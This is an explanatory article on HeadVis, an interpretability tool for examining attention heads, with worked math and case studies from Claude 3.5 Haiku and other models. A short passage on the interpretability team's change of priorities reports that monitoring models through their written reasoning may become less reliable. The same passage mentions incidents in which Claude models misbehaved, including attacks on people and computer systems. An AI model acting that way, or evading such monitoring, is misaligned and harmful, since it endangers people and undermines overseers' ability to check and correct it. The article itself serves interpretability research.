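# HeadVis: Anthropic's tool for investigating attention heads in language models

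## What HeadVis is and what an attention head computes

HeadVis is an interactive tool for studying attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published it on 4 May 2026. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and uses it to examine four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older and smaller models. A public demonstration covers every head of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with downloadable weights, and some of the heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic also released the interface's code so that other researchers can connect it to their own models.

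HeadVis is a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network carries out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers have often studied heads on prompts for a single task, such as multiple-choice questions. HeadVis shows what a head does across a broad sample of ordinary text (the full distribution), and Luger and colleagues report that this rarely matches what the head appears to do on a single task.

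### From tokens to an attention pattern

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split can depend on details as small as a space. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, "Ralph" is a single token when it follows a space and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when it doesn't. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

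Claude and Gemma are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Inside a transformer, each token has its own vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer then reads the vector and adds to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The layers alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which consist of units called neurons and process each token's vector separately.

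An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. The original transformer had eight per layer. Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small recent model, has 24 layers with eight heads each, or 192 in all (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Engineers usually write the layer so that it joins the heads' results before one last multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum with one term for each head, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

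Take a token at which the head is working, the query token, with residual stream vector $x_q$. Take also some token at or before it, the key token, with vector $x_k$. The head multiplies $x_q$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a much shorter vector, the query, and multiplies $x_k$ by a matrix $W_K$ to get the key. Both have $d_{\text{head}}$ entries, often 64 or 128. Training sets the numbers in these matrices, and they stay the same for every text. The attention score is the dot product of query and key (multiply matching entries, then add up), divided by the square root of $d_{\text{head}}$:

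$$s_{qk} = \frac{x_q^T W_Q^T W_K x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The division is there because a dot product with many terms tends to be large. If the entries of the query and key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would push the next step into a range where training makes almost no progress. Elhage and colleagues leave the division out of their formulas, which changes only the scale of the scores.

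That next step is the softmax. It turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

$$A_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j \le q} e^{s_{qj}}}$$

The sum runs over the query token and all tokens before it. A mask excludes later tokens because the model has to predict them. The shares $A_{qk}$ make up the attention pattern.

What remains is the content that the head moves. For each key token it computes $W_O W_V x_k$: the matrix $W_V$ squeezes the vector down to a short one, and $W_O$ expands the result back to the size of the residual stream. The head weights these vectors by the attention pattern and adds their sum to the residual stream of the query token:

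$$\text{output}_q = \sum_{k \le q} A_{qk}\, W_O W_V x_k$$

In this example with invented numbers, a toy head with $d_{\text{head}} = 4$ processes the text "Sally says she", and the query token is "she". Because $d_{\text{head}} = 4$, the dot products are divided by 2. $W_Q$ turns the vector of "she" into the query (2, 0, 1, 0). The table gives each token's key and two entries of the vector the head would write if it attended only to that token.

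| Key token | Key | Dot product | Score | Share | $W_O W_V x_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| says | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 2) |
| she | (0, 3, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The shares are $e^2 \approx 7.39$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^0 = 1$, each divided by their total of 11.11. The output is the weighted sum of the last column, about (2.1, 0.6), so most of the content the head adds at "she" comes from "Sally".

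The formulas split into two circuits. The product $W_Q^T W_K$, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_O W_V$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it has attended. Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show that the two can be studied separately. One runs the model once, records all the attention patterns, and then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In the attention-only models of their paper, everything computed in the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

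These are the formulas for plain attention. Many models also use rotary positional embeddings, which alter the query and key according to their tokens' positions in the text, so the score depends on those positions as well as on the two residual streams. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this complicates their own method of explaining scores.

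### Induction heads

The induction head, the best-known type of attention head, illustrates both circuits. It continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. In a sequence of the form [A][B] ... [A], it attends from the second A back to B and makes B more likely as the next token. Lin and Chanin show an induction head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B on a passage that repeats the species name "Glenea anticepunctata". At each token of the name, the head attends to the token that followed its previous occurrence.

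A and B can be any tokens. A head could also seem to do induction by copying earlier words that plausibly fit the spot. To rule this out, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no familiar phrase can help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends and copies in the way just described on such sequences. Real heads do so to varying degrees, so the boundary is a little soft.

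The key for B has to match a query from A, but B's embedding contains no information about the token before it. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, adds this information. It attends from each token to the one just before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream, so the vector at B includes a record that A came before it. The induction head's QK circuit matches this record against the A at the query token, and its OV circuit copies B. Olsson and colleagues note that a model with a single layer cannot have induction heads, because the mechanism takes two heads in sequence. In larger models the match is often "fuzzy", meaning that the earlier token only needs to resemble A. For instance, it may be the same word in another language.

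### Features and sparse dictionaries

To find information such as the previous-token head's record that A came before the current token, researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of residual stream vectors that each tend to stand for one recognisable thing. The individual entries of a vector usually mean little. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap slightly, so researchers can't read the features one entry at a time.

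A sparse dictionary is a second model that researchers train to find them. It has an encoder, which computes how strongly each feature is active at a token, and a decoder, which stores a direction $d_i$ for each feature. The dictionary rewrites a vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the activations $f_i$ are zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, which pushes the dictionary towards a short list for each token. Several designs exist. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations of one layer, and a transcoder predicts one layer's activations from another's. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which handles many layers at once. One of their features was active on words that mark something as unusual,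 such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional".

HeadVis uses a dictionary of ten million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had used the same dictionary to study how the model breaks lines of text. The dictionary is a "weakly causal" crosscoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. A feature's name is someone's interpretation of the text on which it is active, and no reconstruction is exact. The value of these dictionaries is also in dispute. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) cites four studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did not always do better than simpler baselines.

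If we use a dictionary to write $x_q$ and $x_k$ each as a sum of features, the attention score splits into contributions from pairs of features. Elhage and colleagues couldn't do this in their 2021 framework because they had no way to extract features at the time, as Chris Olah, a co-author, recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Kamath and colleagues published the feature-pair method in July 2025, and HeadVis includes it. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still wrote in February 2026 that researchers "lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token". That seems too strong, though the feature-pair method explains only one query token and one key token at a time, on one text.

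### Why a head is harder to display than a neuron

Researchers have looked at attention patterns since the original transformer paper, in which Vaswani and colleagues printed some in an appendix and remarked that individual heads had clearly learned different tasks. But a pattern on one sentence shows only what the head did on that sentence. Kamath and colleagues labelled heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku by their roles on particular prompts, but said they did not expect the heads to play only those roles on broader text.

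For some years, researchers have been able to study a neuron or feature on a page that shows the passages from a large sample of text on which it is most active, with each token coloured by how strongly the unit activates on it. Gerstner and Schütze describe several such tools for neurons. Neel Nanda put Neuroscope online in 2022, showing the top passages for each neuron in a range of models. Neuron viewer followed in 2024 with passages from lower ranges of activation and tentative explanations by GPT-4. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models in November 2026, according to its own list of posts.

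Such pages can mislead even for a neuron. In many recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that can each be positive or negative, so a large positive activation can come from two positives or two negatives. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the open model OLMo-7B whose output pushes the model's prediction towards or away from the word "again". The passages with the largest positive activations, the ones such a page would show, had no obvious pattern. When the signs differed in one of the two possible ways, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead", which has no obvious tie to "again". The link to "again" appeared only when both numbers were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. In those cases, "again" was often the right next word or a plausible one.

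Luger and colleagues set out to make a similar page for heads, which they say is harder because heads are high rank, combine two circuits, and act across a full context window.

Rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix can read from or write to. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so its output has rank 1. A head's score is a sum of $d_{\text{head}}$ products, and different products can reflect different reasons to attend. In the toy example, "Sally" got its whole score through the first entry of the query, and "says" got its score through the third. A list of the tokens that this head attends to most would mix the two reasons together without showing that there are two. Kamath and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model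 completes with "Sue". Features for "Mary" at the query token interacted with features for "token after 'Mary'" at the key token. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle interacted with each other separately, with little interaction between the two groups. This requires a rank of at least 2, and a head with 64 or 128 dimensions can have a much higher rank. Whether anyone can understand an object of such high rank is itself a theoretical problem.

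The two circuits also make a head harder to interpret than a neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so a display of when it is active covers much of what there is to know about it. A head's attention pattern comes from the QK circuit alone and does not show what the head writes, so two heads with identical patterns could have quite different effects. Describing each circuit separately is not enough either, because the combination can have effects that neither description suggests. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends back to "keep" and raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The OV circuit's output depends on "keep" and not on whether the query token is "in" or "at", so the head must also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

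Attention is hard to interpret across the context window (the stretch of text that the model processes at once), partly because there are so many numbers to examine. Gerstner and Schütze cut their sample texts off at 1,024 tokens. A neuron has 1,024 final activations on a text of that length, one per token, and it is easy to colour the text with them. A head has 524,800 shares, one for every query token paired with every key token at or before it. These shares also depend on one another through the softmax. If "Sally" in the toy example had a score of 0 instead of 2, the share of "says" would rise from 0.24 to 0.58 with no change in its own score. So a head may attend to one token because all the others have low scores, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to identify the important cases of this.

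## How the tool works and who can use it

Because there are so many attention shares, HeadVis shows summaries first and individual shares only when the user asks for them. The user starts from a plot of all the heads, picks a head, reads texts where it attends strongly, and then looks at the attention between a single query token and a single key token. In the version Anthropic's researchers use, the user can also enter a new text and see where the head attends in it.

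### Choosing a head

Each point in the opening scatter plot is one head. The user can set each axis and the colour to show the head's layer, its number within the layer, or one of several metrics that summarise its attention patterns over the whole sample of text. Luger and colleagues suggest looking at heads with extreme values on a metric, because those heads often do something interpretable.

They found induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a metric called the induction score. It is the average attention share over all pairs of tokens that fit the [A][B] ... [A] pattern exactly. If $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, the score is

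$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(q,k)\in P} A_{qk}, \qquad P = \{(q,k) : k < q,\ t_{k-1} = t_q\}$$

The condition $t_{k-1} = t_q$ means that the token just before the key token is the same as the query token. In "Sally Smith met Sally", this holds when the query is the second "Sally" and the key is "Smith". A head that gives "Smith" 80% of its attention for that query adds 0.8 to the sum. Olsson and colleagues used the same measure on repeated sequences of random tokens, whereas HeadVis applies it to ordinary text. This shows how much literal induction a head does in practice, but it can also count attention that random tokens would help exclude, such as that of a head that attends to "Smith" because it attends to all surnames.

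The score misses inexact matches because the two tokens have to be identical. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku matches on rhyme, attending from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Dream" and "gleam" are different tokens, so this pair is not in $P$ and the attention adds nothing to the score. The same head also did some ordinary induction. An exact repetition can also fall outside $P$ if the tokenizer splits the word differently the second time, as it does when "Ralph" follows a space in only one of the two places. Luger and colleagues still found the score useful. But they found that literal copying was common among induction heads in early layers, while those in middle layers tended to match more loosely. A low score in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that a head doesn't do induction.

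Two other metrics are simpler. The previous-token score is the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it, and the self-attention score is the average share it gives to itself. A previous-token head should rank near the top by previous-token score.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. For one query token it is

$$H_q = -\sum_{k \le q} A_{qk} \log A_{qk}$$

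and averaging over query tokens gives a figure for the head. Entropy is zero when all the attention goes to one token. It is highest when every available token gets an equal share. In the toy example from the previous section, "she" gave shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to the three tokens of "Sally says she". With natural logarithms the entropy is 0.83, which is about as spread out as equal attention to 2.3 tokens. The highest possible value grows with the number of tokens available, so entropies measured on texts of different lengths are not directly comparable.

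Luger and colleagues' repository also supports three metrics based on the raw attention scores. These can contain information that the shares lack, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the shares unchanged. All the metrics describe where a head attends rather than what it writes.

### Reading the sample texts

The central view shows texts from the sample with the chosen head's attention marked on them. To select the texts, HeadVis scores each one by the head's largest attention share anywhere in the text. It sorts the texts by score into ten groups (deciles) and takes examples from each. A user can begin with the top group and move down. The lower groups are worth reading because a unit's strongest examples can be misleading, as they were for the OLMo neuron connected with "again".

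The largest attention share in a text is a rough guide to where a head matters. A single pair of tokens can put a long text in the top group, and the share doesn't account for the OV circuit. If that circuit maps the key token's vector to nearly zero, the head can give the token all its attention and still write almost nothing.

Within a text, each token's colour shows the largest share of attention it gives to any key token, so the text needs one colour per token rather than one per pair of tokens. In the toy example, the colour of "she" would correspond to 0.67. Hovering over "she" would mark "Sally" strongly and "says" faintly, showing where the attention goes. Pressing the "t" key switches the colours to the largest share each token receives as a key, which highlights the tokens that others attend to. Because the colours show only maxima, a token that spreads its attention broadly looks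 inactive. For example, a token that attends equally to twenty others gives each of them 5%, so it stays pale even if the head writes a lot there.

HeadVis leaves out the first position, both as a query and as a key, when it takes these maxima. Luger and colleagues give no reason in the repository's README (its introductory documentation), but the ranking would be useless if the first position counted as a query. The first token can only attend to itself, so its share is always exactly 1, and every text would therefore have a maximum of 1.

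HeadVis excludes the first token on the key side, likely because heads often attend to it by default. The softmax makes a head's attention shares add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, so the attention has to go somewhere. Trained models commonly put it on the first token, which is often a special marker for the start of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink. If the sink were included, the top examples for many heads would mostly show this default behavior.

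### From many texts to one pair of tokens

Beside the sample texts, HeadVis lists the tokens the head attends to most on average and the query tokens from which it attends most strongly. For one middle-layer head of Claude 3.5 Haiku, both lists are mostly places, with some people and team names. Luger and colleagues could tell from these lists what kind of words the head deals with, but not which place it would attend to from which other place. A histogram of the distance between query and key tokens adds some information about position. For a pure previous-token head, the whole histogram would be at a distance of one.

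Another view helps users find groups among the head's own vectors. HeadVis takes the token pairs with the largest outputs, meaning the longest vectors $A_{qk} W_O W_V x_k$, and applies principal component analysis (PCA) separately to their queries, keys and outputs. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, so a plot in two or three dimensions keeps as much of the variation as possible. If the points form clusters, the head may have several behaviours, but this is only a hint because PCA discards most of the dimensions. Choosing pairs by output size also makes up for one weakness of the sample texts, because it excludes pairs with a high attention share but a negligible output.

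The released code can also display UMAP plots. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and the distances it shows between groups are less reliable. In either kind of plot, a user can circle a group of points by hand and save a label for it.

When a query token and key token look interesting, the user can ask HeadVis to list the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score and to the head's output. In Anthropic's internal version, these attributions work in real time for any pair of tokens, using the ten-million-feature dictionary. The internal version can also rank all the model's heads by the share of attention they give to a chosen pair of tokens, which helps the user find other heads that may be involved. Luger and colleagues used this ranking to find an earlier head that had written the information a later head was reading.

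### The code behind the interface

The system has three parts. An offline script processes the dataset once and saves the results as files. A browser front end displays them. An optional server runs the model when a user asks for something the script has not computed.

For each head, the script computes the attention patterns and the metrics, picks sample texts from each decile, and fits the PCA. Saving every pattern in full would take up far too much space, so the format keeps only the largest shares for each query token, or those above a threshold. It stores each remaining share next to one whole number that identifies the pair of tokens:

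$$\text{index} = q \times n + k$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text, and positions count from zero. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the share that token 500 gives to token 20 has the index 512,020. Dividing this index by 1,024 gives back 500, with a remainder of 20. If the script kept ten shares per query token, it would save about 10,000 numbers for this text, roughly 2% of the total. The interface can't display the shares the script dropped, so weak attention spread over many tokens may be missing even when a user hovers over the right word.

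The front end needs only these files. It checks for a saved attribution with the right head, text and token positions before requesting one from the server. Anthropic's public demonstration of Claude 3.5 Haiku can therefore run without a live model, and it includes saved attributions for a few examples from the HeadVis paper. This lets Anthropic show the model's heads while keeping its weights private. The web address records the chosen head, the decile and even a particular attribution, so researchers can share a link to an exact pair of tokens.

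The server has six functions, called endpoints, that the front end can use:

| Endpoint | What it makes possible | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `add_custom_sequence` | Typing in any text and seeing the head's attention on it | The model and its tokenizer |
| `delete_custom_sequence` | Deleting such a text | Access to the saved files |
| `project_to_umap` | Seeing where a typed text lies in the PCA plot | The model and the saved PCA |
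| `save_umap_clusters` | Saving labels for groups of points | Access to the saved files |
| `qk_attributions` | Splitting an attention score into pairs of features | A trained sparse dictionary |
| `ov_attributions` | Splitting a head's output into pairs of features | A trained sparse dictionary |

For most outside users, the largest obstacle to attributions is that they require a dictionary. Training one is a project in itself, so in practice these users depend on dictionaries others have published. Everything else on the list takes at most one run of the model on the text.

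### What Anthropic released

Anthropic published a working front end, but the offline script and the server are skeletons. Their functions have names and detailed descriptions of the data they must produce, but the user has to supply the code. Luger and colleagues expect a coding model to write it. They suggest giving the script to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asking it, for example, to run the script on GPT-2 with the OpenWebText dataset for all heads in layers 5 and 8.

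This makes the tool adaptable to almost any transformer, since only the parts that extract attention and vectors depend on the model. But the front end accepts any file in the right format, even if a metric in it was calculated wrongly, so mistakes can go unnoticed. For instance, someone who forgets to exclude the first position when ranking texts would still get a normal-looking page, but with badly chosen examples. Two groups that each write their own script may also get slightly different induction scores, so it is safest to compare scores within one installation.

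Anthropic left out some features that its researchers had found useful internally, including the ranking of heads for a chosen pair of tokens, which none of the six endpoints provides. Support for custom text is less clear. The HeadVis paper says the open-source release does not include input of custom sequences, but the README specifies an endpoint for it, with a delete button and a separate view for the results. These statements could both be correct if the release contains the display and the specification but not Anthropic's server code. However, the attribution endpoints are also unwritten, and the paper describes attribution as a normal server function, so the missing code may not explain why the paper treats custom text differently. Either way, users who want to enter their own text should expect to need the server function written first.

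Users should not count on corrections from Anthropic. The README describes the repository as an unmaintained reference implementation, and Anthropic does not accept contributions to it. At release, its history consisted of a single upload.

### HeadVis on Neuronpedia

Most people who want to look at heads don't need the code. On 9 June 2026, five weeks after Anthropic's publication, Lin and Chanin announced that Neuronpedia had added HeadVis in collaboration with Anthropic. The Neuronpedia version covered 37 models and more than 36,000 heads, with a page for each head. Anyone can open these pages in a browser, link to them, embed them in another site, or download the underlying data.

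The pages follow the same design with some additions. When a user hovers over a token, orange lines connect it to the earlier tokens it attends to, and grey lines connect it to the later tokens that attend to it. On the "Glenea anticepunctata" passage in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, the orange lines make the induction pattern visible at a glance.

Neuronpedia replaced the scatter plot with a "head finder", which lists the heads with the highest values on a chosen metric. Lin and Chanin used it to pick their induction head from the 192 in that model. The finder is more necessary in larger models such as Meta's *Llama3.3-70B-IT*, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total. On Neuronpedia's page for that model, the available metrics are induction score, previous-token score, attention entropy and self-attention. A head that is remarkable in some other way will not stand out on any of these lists,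 and even induction can go partly unnoticed, as the rhyming head shows.

All the Neuronpedia data comes from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. The Pile is a large public collection of text for training language models, which the research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020. Using the same texts throughout makes it easier to compare heads across models. But several of the models, including the Llama model and Gemma 3 27B, are versions that their developers trained further for conversation. The Pile is older than today's chat assistants and doesn't use their conversation formats. A head that mainly tracks who is speaking in a chat, or the instructions in the system prompt, could therefore look inactive or seem to do something else on these pages. For a chat model, the "full distribution" covers only this sample of text, which leaves out much of what people use the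 model for.

### Earlier tools for viewing attention

HeadVis had several predecessors. *BertViz* runs inside a programming notebook and draws attention for models such as BERT, GPT-2 and T5. It extends a visualisation tool by Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer. Its head view shows the attention of one or more heads in a layer, and its model view shows a small picture of every head in every layer. Luger and colleagues note that BertViz can also explain an attention pattern through individual entries of the query and key vectors. However, it works on a single prompt, so users have to guess which text will bring out a head's behaviour.

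A later tool, exBERT, added a search feature. According to Luger and colleagues, users could match their own input against an annotated collection of texts to check whether what they saw in one sentence also happened elsewhere. The search still started from the user's sentence.

The closest relative of HeadVis is AttentionViz, which Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, built to show patterns across many inputs at once. For each head, it places the queries and keys from many sentences in a single plot. The idea rests on a simple identity:

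$$\lVert q - k \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - 2\, q \cdot k$$

If the vectors have similar lengths, a query and a key that lie close together also have a large dot product, so the head tends to attend from one to the other. Yeh and colleagues normalise the vectors, then reduce them to two or three dimensions with UMAP or a similar method, which distorts some of the distances. The supported models listed on the *AttentionViz* web page include BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer, which processes images in small patches. In vision transformers, Yeh and colleagues found that some heads group patches by hue and others by brightness.

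AttentionViz already visualized heads over a sample of data, and it plotted queries and keys together, while HeadVis plots them separately using PCA. HeadVis emphasizes the original texts more and also plots the head's outputs, so a user can see whether query-key pairs that differ in the QK circuit also produce different outputs.

Other tools start from a model's prediction and search for the parts responsible. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger identifies the heads, neurons and dictionary features that contributed to a given behaviour on a given prompt, and has pages of dataset examples for these components. *LM Transparency Tool* (2024), from researchers at Meta and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, traces a prediction back from the top layer, shows the important part of the information flow, and attributes changes to individual heads. These tools help explain why a model gave a certain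 answer, while HeadVis is for someone who already has a head in mind and wants to know what else it does. A researcher could use one of them to find a head that contributed to a prediction, then use HeadVis to check how that head usually behaves on other texts.

Unlike earlier viewers, HeadVis lets users go from an attention pattern to the features behind it, and from one head to others that feed it. Luger and colleagues write that two of their four case studies would have been much harder without these functions. Outside users benefit less than Anthropic's researchers because they need their own dictionary for the attributions and have to build the ranking of heads themselves.

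### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic may not do much more work of this kind. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, that the company's interpretability team had changed direction substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on research that is likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what a model is thinking at other levels of detail.

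Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Developers and evaluators often monitor a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning, which may become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. The team has also investigated why Claude models misbehaved in real incidents, some of which involved attacks on people and computer systems.

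HeadVis fits the older programme better. Luger and colleagues want to learn from individual heads how to break attention layers down into better units, and it is unclear when that work would be complete. They published in May 2026, when by Lindsey's account the change was already under way. Anthropic's October 2026 collection of preliminary results had only one item, an improved method for reading out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. This is consistent with the new direction, though one collection is weak evidence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move earlier, in December 2025, when Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were shifting from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear more directly on the safety of advanced AI.

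Researchers elsewhere will probably have to do more of the work on attention heads, starting from the Neuronpedia pages and an unmaintained front end. Heads remain relevant under the new priorities, because an investigation into a model's behaviour can depend on which part of a long text influenced it. Luger and colleagues proposed a project that would suit both programmes. It would use HeadVis on long conversations to study how a system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start) continues to guide the model many messages later.

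## Observing a head on ordinary text: the line-width head

The simplest way to use HeadVis is to read the texts on which a head attends strongly and describe what it does there. Luger and colleagues did this with a head of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic researchers already knew from a study of how the model breaks lines of text. On ordinary text, the head also did two things unrelated to line breaks. Researchers had already seen similar surprises in other models.

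### Heads known from a single task

Researchers first described successor heads in 2023. These heads map an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". To isolate this behaviour, the researchers passed a token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer and the head's OV circuit, then checked which next token the result favoured. This procedure skips the attention pattern and shows only what the head does with the tokens a researcher chooses. On the models' training data, the heads helped predict the next item in a series, but they also performed other tasks. The researchers called them polysemantic, meaning that one head has several unrelated behaviours.

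The second case comes from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers found "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. These heads could have been matching the specific letters A to D, or something like "the third item in a list". To test this, the researchers compressed each head's queries and keys to three dimensions, which did no harm on the normal questions, and then changed the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with semicolons or full stops made no significant difference. With random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed heads kept a third to a half of their effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly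 at the task and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

So the heads respond partly to an item's place in a list and partly to the familiar letters. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) describes them more simply as encoding the order of the options. Neither description covers what the heads do on ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues tested only multiple-choice prompts, and they note that they have no evidence about text prediction in general.

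The third head had looked harmful. Researchers gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and Mary then hands some milk to someone. The sentence stops before the name, and the model can correctly predict "John". Several heads raise the probability of "John", but a few lower it, including L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, with both numbered from zero). In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied this head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They replaced the head's output with its average and collected the places where the model's predictions got worse. They then sampled from the 5% of places where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit.

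In 80% of the sampled cases, earlier parts of the model were predicting a word that had already appeared in the text, and L10H7 attended back to that word and made it less likely. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again, and L10H7 suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". In the sentence about John and Mary, the copied word is the right answer, so this generally useful behaviour looks like a mistake.

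McDougall and colleagues also measured how much of the head this explains. They built a reduced version of L10H7 that could do nothing except suppress copying, and compared the model's predictions with the original ones:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{reduced}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{reduced}}$ is the average change in the model's predictions when the reduced head replaces the original, and $D_{\text{removed}}$ is the change when the head's direct effect is replaced by its average. Both are KL divergences, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The result was 76.9%, which leaves almost a quarter of the head's effect unexplained. The researchers also could not say exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly. Still, few descriptions of a head include such a figure, and the description of the line-width head does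 not.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, how many are allowed, and whether the next word fits. This is harder for a language model than for a human reader, because its input is a list of tokens that does not include their lengths.

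Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They took ordinary prose, removed the newlines (the tokens that end a line), and wrapped the text again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The counting starts in the first layer, where several heads each make a rough estimate. Each of these heads attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of its attention still on the newline therefore indicates how far along the line the current token is. Since tokens average about four characters, the head can convert this position into a character count. Suppose a head attends only to the newline for eight tokens and then shifts away over the next eight. It writes an estimate of about 32 characters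 when all its attention is on the newline, and about 64 when none is. It then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93% of the variance in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

The model stores the count as a position along a curve in the residual stream. The curve lies almost entirely within six dimensions, and ten dictionary features each cover a part of it. Later "boundary heads" compare the count with the line width. Their QK circuits rotate the count and width curves so that a query for the current count matches a key for a slightly larger width, and the head attends to the newline when the line is nearly full. A single boundary head's output is about the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model needs several heads with different offsets to distinguish these cases.

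Finally, the model combines the remaining space with the length of the likely next word. In the main example, the line had reached 42 of 50 characters and the likely next word, " aluminum.", needed ten more, so the model predicted a newline. Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the model's internal count, which changed whether it broke the line. Deleting the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a newline.

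The line-width heads supply the second quantity in the comparison by measuring, at newline tokens, the length of the line that has just ended. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads less closely than the counting and boundary heads. They found that the model seems to use a similar counting method with a partly different set of heads, but they did not determine how it combines the lengths of several lines into one estimate of the width.

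They also suggested that the mechanism was so clear because line breaking is a natural task for a language model and comes up constantly in training. That is a sensible reason to study the task, but even a natural task shows only the part of a head's behavior that is relevant to it.

### Three behaviours in one head

Luger and colleagues opened the heads from the line-breaking study in HeadVis and noticed that one of the line-width heads, in an early layer, was also active on text with no line breaks nearby. They found three behaviours by looking at which tokens attended to which:

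| Behaviour | Example | The head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Years | "1776", split into "1" and "776" | From "776" to "1" |
| Long words | "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability" | From "ability" to "interpret" |
| Newlines | Two successive line ends | From a newline to the previous newline |

The first two exist because of the tokenizer, which splits every year from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit and breaks many long words into pieces. The newline behaviour was already known from the line-breaking study, where character-counting heads in the previous layer help this head. As Luger and colleagues read more examples, few fell outside the three groups.

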